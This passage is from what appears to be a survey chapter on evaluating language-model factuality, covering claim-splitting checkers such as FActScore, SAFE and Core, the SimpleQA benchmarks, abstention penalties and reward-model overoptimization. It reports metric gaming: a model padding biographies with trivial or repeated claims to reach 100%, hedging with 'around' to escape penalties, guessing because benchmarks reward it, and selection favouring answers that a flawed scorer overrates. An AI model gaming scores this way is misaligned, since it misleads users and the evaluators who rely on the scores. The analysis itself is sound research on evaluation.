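Min and colleagues then examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts. Only 13 contradicted a specific sentence in Wikipedia. Another 7 were marked unsupported because Wikipedia would probably have mentioned them if they were true, 5 were subjective, and 3 were labeling mistakes. In one of these mistakes, a labeler rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*, which appears on the newspaper's Wikipedia page but not on his.

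### Automating the check

The automatic version has a language model do the splitting, retrieves Wikipedia passages for each fact, and asks a judge model whether the fact is true. One variant also tests how predictable the fact's words are from Wikipedia's text, and accepts the fact only if it passes both checks. These were the results for the two best variants:

| Who checked the facts | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
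|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| A LLaMA model with retrieval and the word test | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |

Min and colleagues report an error below 2 percentage points, but achieving it requires choosing the better variant for each system. A researcher without human labels wouldn't know which to choose and could be off by as much as 10 points. Both variants still ranked the three systems correctly.

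ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately than the LLaMA variant, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts, which inflated its totals. The LLaMA variant's totals were usually closer to the human ones because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections roughly cancelled out. The checker that best estimates a model's average may therefore not be the best at deciding whether a particular claim is supported.

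The automatic version of FActScore made it possible to score 6,500 biographies, which would have cost $26,000 to score by hand. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar factual precision, but GPT-4 included 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT included 37. The extra information does not raise GPT-4's FActScore.

### SAFE

In 2024, Google DeepMind introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which checks facts against Google Search instead of Wikipedia. A language model carries out five steps:

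1. Split the response into individual facts.
2. Rewrite each fact so that it makes sense alone, for example by changing "It was built for the 1889 World's Fair" to "The Eiffel Tower was built for the 1889 World's Fair".
3. Discard facts that are irrelevant to the question.
4. Write a search query for each remaining fact, read the results and refine the query, five times in all.
5. Decide whether the search results support the fact.

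Rewriting a claim so that it stands alone can require adding context as well as replacing pronouns. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a podcast on electric cars in which John Smith supports government regulation. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a search might find that he opposes regulation in healthcare, and the checker would then reject an accurate claim. They suggest testing a rewritten claim by adding all the available context and seeing whether the verdict changes.

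The relevance check is the most criticised step. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports the objection that the check also removes many verifiable claims. In the example passage, a strict check might drop the true claim about the World's Fair because the user didn't ask about it. If the claim about Parisians stayed in and failed, this deletion would lower the model's score from 2/4 to 1/3.

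### Rewarding detail with F1@K

Factual precision alone favours short answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and found that precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. They also tested Min and colleagues' suggestion that early errors might cause later ones. When they planted an error in the first sentence, the rest of the biography was about as accurate as it was without the error. They concluded that precision falls because the model runs out of facts it has learned well and moves on to details it is less likely to get right.

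SAFE's developers therefore combined precision with a measure of how many supported facts a response contains. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the formula. Let *S* be the number of supported facts, *N* the number of unsupported ones, and *K* the number of supported facts a user would want. Then

*P* = *S*/(*S* + *N*), *R* = min(*S*/*K*, 1), and F1@K = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*),

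with a score of 0 if *S* is 0. *P* is precision, *R* stands in for recall (the share of the wanted facts that the response supplies), and F1@K is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

Compare the example passage, with two supported claims out of four, and the one-sentence answer "It is about 330 metres tall":

| Answer | Precision | F1@1 | F1@2 | F1@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example passage | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
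| One sentence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

The one-sentence answer wins if *K* is 1, ties if *K* is 2 and loses if *K* is 4. Whoever sets *K* decides how much inaccuracy a reader should accept in exchange for more information.

When *S* is at most *K*, the formula simplifies to 2*S*/(*S* + *N* + *K*). If a response has fewer than *K* supported facts, adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For example, a response that scores 0.8 would gain, on average, from adding a claim with a 45% chance of being supported.

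Researchers have not agreed on how to choose *K*. *VERISCORE* (2024), which adopted the measure, sets *K* to the median number of claims per response among all the responses being compared, separately for each type of question. Adding a model that writes long responses can therefore lower the other models' scores. In *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to using one *K* for every prompt, because simple questions need fewer facts than complex ones.

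### SAFE against human labelers

SAFE's developers compared its verdicts with the labels from the FActScore study. The Decoder reports that SAFE matched the labelers on 72% of 16,011 facts. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports that SAFE was correct in 76 of a sample of 100 disagreements. If that sample was typical, the labelers were wrong on about 21% of all the facts and SAFE on about 7%, not counting facts on which they made the same mistake.

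The developers called this performance "superhuman". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of such claims, replied that the word might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker, and VentureBeat agreed that a fair test would need expert fact-checkers. The labelers were freelancers earning $15 to $25 an hour. Their task also differed from SAFE's, because they were told to use only Wikipedia while SAFE could search the web. A labeler who correctly reported that Wikipedia didn't support a true fact could therefore appear to be wrong.

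Zhao and colleagues removed this difference by giving three labelers full access to the internet. They took the majority verdict on 786 facts from biographies as correct and tested three automatic methods, including their own, BAFE:

| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per response | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 40 seconds |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
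| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

SAFE's labels differed from people's on 15.5% of these facts, about twice the 7% estimated above. Mistakes made by both SAFE and the original labelers could explain some of the gap.

FActScore did badly mainly because it checked claims against only one Wikipedia page per biography. For example, it rejected the true statement that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because the page on Lanny Flaherty, the subject of the biography, didn't include it.

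BAFE checks Wikipedia first and runs a single web search only for facts that fail. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE's repeated searches often returned duplicates, and think the extra text sometimes distracted the judge model. FaStFact, which *ElementCheck* (2026) describes, uses fewer searches by first asking how confident the model is about a claim. But it may never look up the claim that Eiffel worked alone if the model is confident about it.

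### How the split changes the score

All these methods divide by the number of claims, so the score can change even if nobody changes their mind about a fact. The example passage can receive at least five different scores:

| Treatment of the passage | Supported claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the World's Fair as irrelevant and reject the claim about Parisians | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| Keep four claims and reject the one about Parisians | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
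| Also divide the third into "Eiffel designed it" and "he did so alone" | 3 of 5 | 0.60 |
| Leave out the claim about Parisians as too vague | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Keep four claims and accept the one about Parisians | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |

The score of 0.60 requires a source worded loosely enough to support "Eiffel designed it", such as a news report that calls him the tower's designer. Splitting the sentence then replaces one false claim with one accepted claim and one false one. The passage's score rises by 10 points, although its wording is the same and no labeler has changed a verdict on the original sentence.

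Splitting text into claims requires a stopping rule, because an instruction to split "as finely as possible" would leave the stopping point unclear. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, one about each state, but also "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Different methods stop at very different points.

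They compared four methods on answers from Microsoft Copilot, including Claimify, which they had developed themselves. People first marked which sentences contained a factual claim:

| Method | Claims extracted | Claims that follow from the text | Factual sentences it took claims from | Non-factual sentences it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 93.9% | 88.3% |
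| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 99.5% | 6.5% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 99.6% | 2.7% |

DnD extracted almost four times as many claims as VeriScore. VeriScore ignored about a third of the factual sentences, while SAFE and DnD extracted claims from nearly everything, including opinions and advice. Neither SAFE nor DnD has instructions for sentences without factual claims, so they were at a disadvantage here. Still, a FActScore-style percentage means little without the name of the method used to split the text.

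### Trivial and repeated claims

A model can raise its score under this method by padding its answer, as it can with the averages in *Truthful AI*. *Core* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is easy. A normal ChatGPT biography of the footballer Adil Rami scored 81.5%. When the prompt asked for something obviously true about him, repeated in different words, the answer repeated several times that he was a footballer and scored 100%.

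Their remedy, also called Core, filters the claims between splitting and checking. The user lists statements that are true of almost anything in the domain, such as "this person exists", or has a language model write them. Core then weights each claim by how surprising it is given those statements:

*w*(claim) = −log *P*(claim | trivial statements).

With natural logarithms, a claim that was 90% likely anyway has a weight of 0.1, and one that was 10% likely has a weight of 2.3. Core chooses the set of claims with the greatest total weight such that no claim implies another. Only those claims go to the checker.

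This also corrects the split in the example passage. "Eiffel designed it alone" implies "Eiffel designed it", so Core can keep only one of them, normally the more surprising claim that he worked alone, and the score returns to 0.50. If a model stated the tower's height ten times, Core would count that claim once.

To test the method, Jiang and colleagues trained a model from the French company Mistral to write trivial or repetitive biographies:

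| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core | SAFE | SAFE with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
| Repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |

GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% on FActScore with trivial biographies. Adding Core cut that score to 0.7% but lowered the scores of ordinary biographies by only a few points. However, Core measures how surprising a claim is rather than how important it is, so an unexpected detail about the tower's rivets would count as much as the name of its designer.

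### Ambiguous claims

Claimify addresses a different weakness: most methods pick one reading of an ambiguous sentence and check only that. It first removes anything unverifiable. A language model then looks for words or grammar with more than one possible meaning and predicts whether a group of readers would probably agree on one, given the question and the surrounding text. If they wouldn't, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. Finally, it splits the remaining text into claims.

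Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B". This could mean that AI advanced both fields at each company, or that it advanced renewable energy at A and sustainable agriculture at B. If, according to the context, A builds solar panels and B reduces farms' water use, Claimify keeps the sentence and rewrites it to state the second meaning. If the context describes both companies only as "environmental pioneers", Claimify discards the sentence.

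This is rare in practice. Claimify dropped 2.4% to 5.4% of sentences as impossible to disambiguate, depending on the language model. Without this stage, its macro F1 for including the verifiable parts of a text and leaving out the rest fell from 83.7% to 75.9%.

Claimify would probably drop "Parisians loved it from the start", either as unverifiable or as ambiguous. Labelers then don't have to argue over whether the sentence is true, but the model isn't penalized for being vague. A developer using such a method can discourage vagueness by reporting the share of dropped sentences next to the score.

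### Missing conditions

A claim can also be clear but leave out something essential. In an answer about gold, SAFE extracted "The price of gold could drop by 20-50% or more", but the original sentence made this conditional on the demand for gold jewellery disappearing, so the checker judged an unconditional forecast that the model never made.

Liu and colleagues had four people read 451 facts that SAFE had extracted from answers to everyday prompts. About 13% were incomplete, and about half of those lacked a condition. On average, SAFE extracted 24.5 facts per response and entirely missed 1.2 statements about time or cause.

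VeriFact adds a repair step. Three language models look for incomplete and missing facts, and a flag from any one of them is enough. This catches 89% of the incomplete facts and 85% of the missing facts that people find, but it also raises many false alarms. A language model then restores the lost conditions and adds the missing links. The false alarms do little harm because a rewritten fact is usually still correct.

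On responses chosen because SAFE had performed poorly on them, the share of incomplete facts fell from 56.7% to 22.5%, and the number of missing facts per response fell from 1.22 to 0.76. GPT-4o measured both results and was also one of the three models in the repair step, which may have biased the results in VeriFact's favor. The improvement is probably real, though, because a version without GPT-4o did almost as well, with 26.3% of facts incomplete and the same number missing.

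When people completed the incomplete facts by hand, the verdict changed for 24.9% of them. Far fewer facts were supported and many more were contradicted, so checkers that drop conditions from claims tend to overestimate accuracy.

Two papers report less serious problems with other splitting steps. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims, mostly from encyclopedic answers. One claim misstated the response, and 13 made no sense without context. *VetScore* (2026), which scores answers to veterinary questions, reports faults in 11 of 120 splits. Correcting them changed the affected scores by an average of 0.07, or 0.006 when averaged over all 120.

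The differences probably come from both the texts and the errors people looked for. A biography is mostly a list of separate facts, while an answer about gold prices connects its claims with words like "if" and "because". A check for misstatements and unclear pronouns can miss a condition dropped during splitting, since the shortened claim still reads well. A project should test its splitting step on the kind of text it will score.

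Other recent methods try to avoid the damage by splitting less. *TriQua* (2026) keeps qualifiers attached to the fact they modify, so "Eiffel designed it" and "alone" would count as one item. *CREDENCE* (2026) explains that some splitting is still worthwhile because a model that judges a three-part scientific claim all at once may accept it when the evidence strongly supports two parts but contradicts the third. It also reports evidence that splitting too finely adds noise.

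### True claims that mislead

A text might say, "Almost 30,000 people climbed the tower in its first week. Forty-seven artists published a protest against it." Both sentences are true, so FActScore would give them full marks. But a reader will assume the artists were reacting to the finished tower, when they had protested two years before it opened.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie that uses this kind of deception. They had GPT-4o-mini list the events in each of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. They then shuffled each list and had the model write a fluent story in the new order. In one example, a woman's outing with another man seems to provoke her partner's violence, although the violence came first in the original.

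One test measured how often a checker scored an accurate summary above a misleading one, where guessing would give 50%. FActScore scored 50.5%. GPT-4o-mini, which also did FActScore's checking, scored 64.2% when it read the whole text instead of separate facts. Splitting the text had removed information the checker needed. The test included no large frontier models, which might do better at reading the whole text.

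One can reply that the misleading story does contain a false claim, about the order of events, which the splitting step failed to extract. Zheng and colleagues took this approach with DoveScore, which checks the events and their order separately and combines the results. They report an improvement of more than 8% over earlier methods that split the text. The best of those scored 56.6%, so DoveScore still makes many mistakes. VeriFact's added statements about time and cause serve the same purpose.

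Splitting can also hide a mix-up between people. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that blends two men named Dick Hanley, one in American football and one in swimming. Wikipedia supports each fact for one man or the other, so the paragraph gets a FActScore of 100%, even though the facts are not all true of either man.

Implication is harder to handle. "Gustave Eiffel's name was on the patent" is true, but as a full answer to "Who designed it?" it suggests that he was the designer. Labelers could also write down what a text implies and check that, but they would have to agree on what an ordinary reader infers. *Truthful AI* tried to solve this problem of interpretation by weighting different readings.

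The main proposal for detecting omissions is to measure recall against a list of facts that a good answer should contain. Liu and colleagues built such lists for 1,096 prompts. When asked why English was not the official language of the United States, Llama 3.1-70B answered only that the country had no official language at the federal level. Its precision was 100%, but its recall was 34% because it never gave a reason.

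Recall depends heavily on where the list of expected facts comes from. GPT-4o included 77% of the expected facts when the lists came from answers by four AI models, including GPT-4o itself, but only 17% when they came from people's answers on Reddit. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead builds its list from documents retrieved for each question and considers how important each fact is.

Facts differ in importance, so one omission can do more damage than many others. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) studied which facts from news articles survive a discussion among several language models. It notes that losing a caveat or a piece of counterevidence can make the remaining facts misleading, even when many survive. To test for this, a judge model receives all the facts from an article and the subset that survived, and decides whether the subset would give readers a "significantly" incorrect understanding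 of the event. This test takes the whole text into account, but it brings back a judgment call that counting claims was meant to avoid.

*AuditFraudBench* (2026) has annotators make a similar judgment about company reports. A company might credit its growth to customer demand without mentioning that it had offered unusually long payment terms or recorded sales too early. Annotators mark such a passage as misleading even if every sentence in it is true. They can do this because evidence from enforcement cases shows them what the company left out. Labelers who score everyday answers have no such evidence, so they are in the same position as WebGPT's labelers when a model quotes selectively.

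## SimpleQA and questions with a single answer

The procedures so far apply to whatever text their contexts produce, but a researcher who only wants to measure a model can choose contexts that make scoring easier. If each question has one short, undisputed answer, a labeler only has to compare the model's answer with an answer key. OpenAI built SimpleQA from such questions in 2024, and the benchmark quickly became a standard test of what models know without searching.

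### How OpenAI chose the questions

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules OpenAI gave the labelers who wrote SimpleQA's questions. Each question had to have a single, indisputable answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right, but asking which city they met in would be acceptable. The answer also had to stay the same over time, so a question about a character's partner in a television series had to name the season. Labelers could not satisfy this rule by adding "as of 2023". They had to link to a page that supported the answer, and the question had to be answerable by the end of 2023.

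The questions also had to be hard. For each question, the writer saw four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. A SimpleQA score is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model errs on the questions people usually ask.

A second labeler then answered each question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI dropped the question if the two answers differed, if the second labeler thought the answer was disputable or might change, or if all the sources came from one website. This left 4,326 questions. In WebGPT, by contrast, disagreements between labelers went into the training data as noise.

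### Three grades and the remaining errors

A ChatGPT model compares each answer with the key and gives one of three grades. One question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer in the key is Wout Weghorst.

| Grade | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Contains the whole reference answer and doesn't contradict it | "Wout Weghorst" |
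| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge | Weghorst, and perhaps Virgil van Dijk too |
| Not attempted | Doesn't give the whole reference answer, but doesn't contradict it | "I don't know" |

In an informal check, the researchers read 300 answers graded by a judge model and disagreed with only two of the grades. Judge models do much worse when they have to decide whether a document supports a long response.

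To estimate how many errors remained in the key, OpenAI had a third labeler answer 1,000 of the questions. The grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. Fifteen of these were grading mistakes, and 13 were mistakes by the labeler, such as giving only a year when the question asked for a month and year. The other 28 came from faults in the questions or the key, so Wei and colleagues estimated the error rate at about 3%. One question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying by road or by air. For another, reputable sources gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

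The estimate assumes that the grader never accepted a wrong answer. It also can't include mistakes that all three labelers shared. Such mistakes are a real possibility because Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions.

### What Google changed

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found more to fix than wrong answers. The original had 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, so a single gap in a model's knowledge could cost it almost 3 points. Nearly a third of all the answers were dates. The researchers, who work at Google, suspect that OpenAI's incentives led some labelers to write many similar questions. They cut the set down in stages:

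| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 |
| Remove questions from sites that restrict AI developers' use of their pages | 1,855 |
| Balance the topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
| Remove ambiguous questions and those with conflicting sources | 1,073 |
| Drop the easiest | 1,000 |

The check for ambiguity and conflicting sources removed 12% of the remaining questions, four times OpenAI's estimate of the error rate. The two figures measure different things, but the earlier steps may also have raised the share of faulty questions. When Haas and colleagues had to choose among similar questions, they preferred ones that three leading models had all got wrong, and a model that answers correctly is also marked wrong if the answer key is wrong.

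They also changed how the grader treats numbers. OpenAI's version required an answer to match the key to its last significant figure. The new key gives a range for each number: usually an exact match for counts up to 50, about 1% either way for medium-sized quantities and about 5% for very large ones. For example, the key to one question gives 8,282 as the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019. An answer of 8,333 used to be marked wrong and is now marked correct. Adding these ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same questions.

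### The example passage as a set of questions

"How tall is the Eiffel Tower?" breaks the rule about stable answers, because a new antenna could change the height again. "How many metres tall did the Eiffel Tower become when it gained a new antenna in March 2022?" would be a fair question. The answer is 330, and with a 1% margin the grader would accept anything from about 327 to 333, but not the old height of 324.

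The claim about the designer is harder to convert. "Who designed it?" could have several answers, so the writer might ask which two engineers in Eiffel's company first had the idea. The only answer is Nouguier and Koechlin, but the question's wording reveals that Eiffel did not work alone, which is what the model got wrong.

The claim about Parisians can't be turned into a question with a single answer. A writer could ask which newspaper published the artists' protest, and any labeler could check the answer, *Le Temps*. But a model could answer that question correctly and still generate the claim that Parisians loved the tower from the start.

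Under the newer instructions, the grader also considers only the part of a response that directly answers the question, and ignores extra information unless it contradicts the answer key. A model that answered the question about the antenna with the whole example passage would get full marks, even though the passage contains a false claim about Eiffel.

### How abstentions should count

Wei and colleagues combine the three grades in an F-score, the harmonic mean of two percentages: the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect ones and *n* abstentions,

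*F* = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*).

"Measuring short-form factuality in large language models" shows that guessing always raises the expected score if the model is more than 50% sure. In fact, guessing raises it whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the score the model would get by abstaining. One more abstention adds 1 to the formula's denominator, while one more attempt adds 2, plus 2 to the numerator if it is right. A model that would score 40% by abstaining should therefore guess even when it is only 21% sure. The same rule applies to adding a claim under F1@K.

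A penalty for wrong answers can set the bar anywhere. Give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, where *t* is the confidence that the scorer wants the model to have before it answers. If the model's best answer has probability *q* of being right, answering earns on average

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

This is positive when *q*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *q*)*t*, which simplifies to *q* > *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 90% sure gains 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points on average by answering, one that is 75% sure breaks even, and one that is 60% sure loses 0.6.

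The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. These are results on SimpleQA Verified from 2025, with the last two columns calculated from the others:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | F-score | Points per 100 questions, penalty 1 | Points per 100 questions, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.6 | 11.7 | −75.5 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 52.3 | 7.2 | −80.2 |
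| o3 | 51.6% | 47.7% | 0.7% | 51.9 | 3.9 | −91.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3 | 2.9 | −29.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | 24.6 | −5.8 | −52.0 |

Claude Opus 4 overtakes Gemini 2.5 Pro once the penalty exceeds about 1.3, which corresponds to a *t* of 57%. With a penalty of 3, all five would have done better by declining every question. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody had told the models about a penalty, and they might have declined more often otherwise.

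Newer models do better. In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues reported that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 77.6% of the questions it attempted in FACTS Parametric, a similar test. That is just enough for a positive score with a penalty of 3. No other model they tested was above 65%.

A model can use a threshold only if it can roughly estimate how likely its answer is to be right. When Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, the answers given with more confidence were more often right, but the models consistently overstated their confidence. Asking the same question repeatedly gave a better estimate for OpenAI's o1-preview. When the researchers asked it a question 100 times, the share of runs that gave the most common answer was roughly the chance that this answer was right.

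The grading rules also have a loophole for hedged answers. If the key is 120,000, the grader marks "100,000" as incorrect but "around 100,000" as not attempted. If an incorrect answer loses 3 points, adding "around" avoids that loss without giving the user more accurate information.

### Why ordinary accuracy scores reward guessing

Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers more than abstentions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a major reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. Some errors begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so a model can't infer a birthday it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, their theory predicts the model will get at least about 20% of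 birthdays wrong at this stage.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers also want high benchmark scores. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, abstaining can never beat a guess that might be right. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore one that has the same knowledge but admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used this kind of all-or-nothing grading. The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

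Better models would still have an incentive to guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web summary of the paper, points out that accuracy can never reach 100% because some questions are impossible to answer. Web search does not remove the incentive either, since a model can still gain by guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

Kalai and colleagues therefore want established benchmarks to penalize errors and to state the threshold in each question's instructions. For *t* = 0.75, the instructions would be to answer only if more than 75% confident, with 3 points deducted for a mistake. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) If the instructions omit the threshold, a model that often abstains may score better or worse than one that rarely does, depending on the threshold used. If they state it, a single model can do best at every threshold by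 adjusting how often it answers. In May 2026, *Nature* published a version of the paper titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

### Objections to penalizing errors

Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page describes the opposite policy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs the benchmark itself and reports only the percentage of correct answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%, so a low score could reflect either limited knowledge or caution. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that there was no penalty for being wrong and that an uncertain guess was more useful than "I don't know". Among the models it retested, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. It retired the scores measured without this instruction, which are not comparable with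 the new ones.

The two policies conflict less than they seem to, because Epoch AI's instruction is equivalent to stating a threshold of *t* = 0. This threshold gives a cleaner measure of a model's factual knowledge, but doesn't show whether the model can identify questions it can't answer correctly. A researcher who wants both measures could ask the same questions twice, once with a threshold of 0 and once with 0.75. Training on the *t* = 0 score would be a mistake, since it would teach the model to guess. Other projects still use the F-score, including *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of frontier models.

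Penalties also magnify errors in the answer key. Suppose the key wrongly rejects 3% of correct answers. A model that is always right would then score 97 − (3 × 3) = 88 points per 100 questions at *t* = 0.75, and 97 − (3 × 9) = 70 at *t* = 0.9. At *t* = 0.99 the penalty is 99, and the same model would score −200. Such a key is unsuitable for thresholds above 97%, so it can't be used to test anything like Hilton's target of 99.9%.

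Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, but that harm depends on the user and the application, so any fixed threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Three grades also can't distinguish a small error from a large one, so an answer of 340 metres for the tower's height loses as much as an answer of 3,400. Finally, their examples concern single questions. They suggest that a biography with any false statement could count as an error, but add that it would be natural to consider how many errors it contains, which again raises the problem of how to count claims.

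### Whether short answers predict long ones

Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that answers short questions accurately also writes accurate long answers. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, tested this by requesting the same facts in short and long answers. They took 600 Wikipedia articles, half very popular and half obscure, and had a language model write five questions about each. Sixteen models answered each question separately, then answered a longer query covering all five facts. A judge model compared the answers with the answer key and agreed with a human annotator more than 90% of the time.

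For nearly every model, the short and long answers about a fact were both right or both wrong 73% to 78% of the time. Much of this agreement could arise by chance. Most models got between 30% and 50% of the facts right, and if a model was right 40% of the time in each format, its two answers would agree 52% of the time by chance. A match rate of 75% would then give a kappa of about 0.48. Much of the agreement also came from facts that the model got wrong both times. When the two answers differed, the short one was usually right, so short questions tend to overestimate accuracy in longer answers.

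Accuracy in the long answers fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. Harder questions may have tended to come later in each query, which would explain part of the drop. The researchers also found that correct answers tended to follow correct answers, and errors to follow errors. They interpret this as momentum, with early mistakes leading to later ones. But even if no answer affects the next, a model will produce long runs of correct answers on popular topics and of errors on obscure ones. The errors that Zhao and colleagues planted in biographies had only a weak, short-lived effect.

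All sixteen models were small, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and larger systems may be more consistent. The closest evidence on larger systems comes from the FACTS suite, which Cheng and colleagues used to test 15 models. Calculated from the published scores, the correlation between the models' rankings on short questions answered from memory and on long grounded answers is only about 0.28. That is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. The two tests also differ in where the facts come from, so the low correlation doesn't show that answer length is the cause. A better test would have leading models answer short questions from memory, then write long answers about the same facts, also from memory.

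Even a strong correlation would apply only to models answering from memory. When Haas and colleagues let models use tools such as web search, they scored almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified. For a system that searches before it answers, the remaining errors are more likely to involve choosing sources, combining them and describing them fairly. Questions with one-word answers don't test any of these skills.

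## Using the score as a training target

SimpleQA measures a finished model, but developers also use scores to choose between answers and to train the model that writes them. Hilton's third property, that selecting high-scoring text is beneficial, concerns these uses. Selection is a harder test of a scoring procedure than measurement is, because it favors texts that the procedure overrates.

### Selecting on a noisy score

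Suppose a model writes twenty answers about the Eiffel Tower, with an average accuracy of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points. If accuracy follows a normal distribution, the most accurate answer will be, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a perfect scorer would pick an answer about 79% accurate on average.

If each score also has independent, normally distributed error with the same 10-point standard deviation, the standard deviation of the scores rises to 10 × √2, or about 14 points. The highest score then averages 86%, but the answer that receives it is 73% accurate on average. Half of the apparent 26-point gain comes from scoring error, and the real gain of 13 points is 71% of what error-free scoring would give.

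Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If *X* is accuracy, with mean *μ*, and *Z* is independent normal error with mean zero, an answer with score *s* has an expected accuracy of

*μ* + (*s* − *μ*) × Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*)).

The fraction is the share of the apparent gain that is real. Its square root is the real gain divided by the gain a perfect scorer would give.

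| Var(*Z*) relative to Var(*X*) | Share of the apparent gain that is real | Real gain relative to a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 89% |
| 1 | 50% | 71% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 9 | 10% | 32% |

Averaging four independent labels per answer would move a project from the second row to the first. The fraction is always positive, so with this kind of error, choosing from more answers keeps improving the result, though by less than the scores rise.

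### Selecting too hard

If the scorer makes systematic errors, choosing from more answers can make the result worse. Suppose one answer in a thousand only repeats that the Eiffel Tower is a tower, with ten citations, and the scorer gives it the highest score. An answer like this will be chosen about 1% of the time from 10 answers, 63% from 1,000, and 99% from 5,000. As the number of answers grows, the chosen ones improve at first, because selection removes ordinary mistakes, and then become useless. Reinforcement learning can reach that point sooner, because each reward makes the model more likely to produce such answers.

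Measuring this would take a huge number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized answers against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. As optimization continued, the gold score rose and later fell, while the smaller model's own score kept rising.

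The formulas use the distance *d* between the optimized model and the original. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For the best of *n* answers, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The average gold score, starting from zero, follows

best of *n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*),

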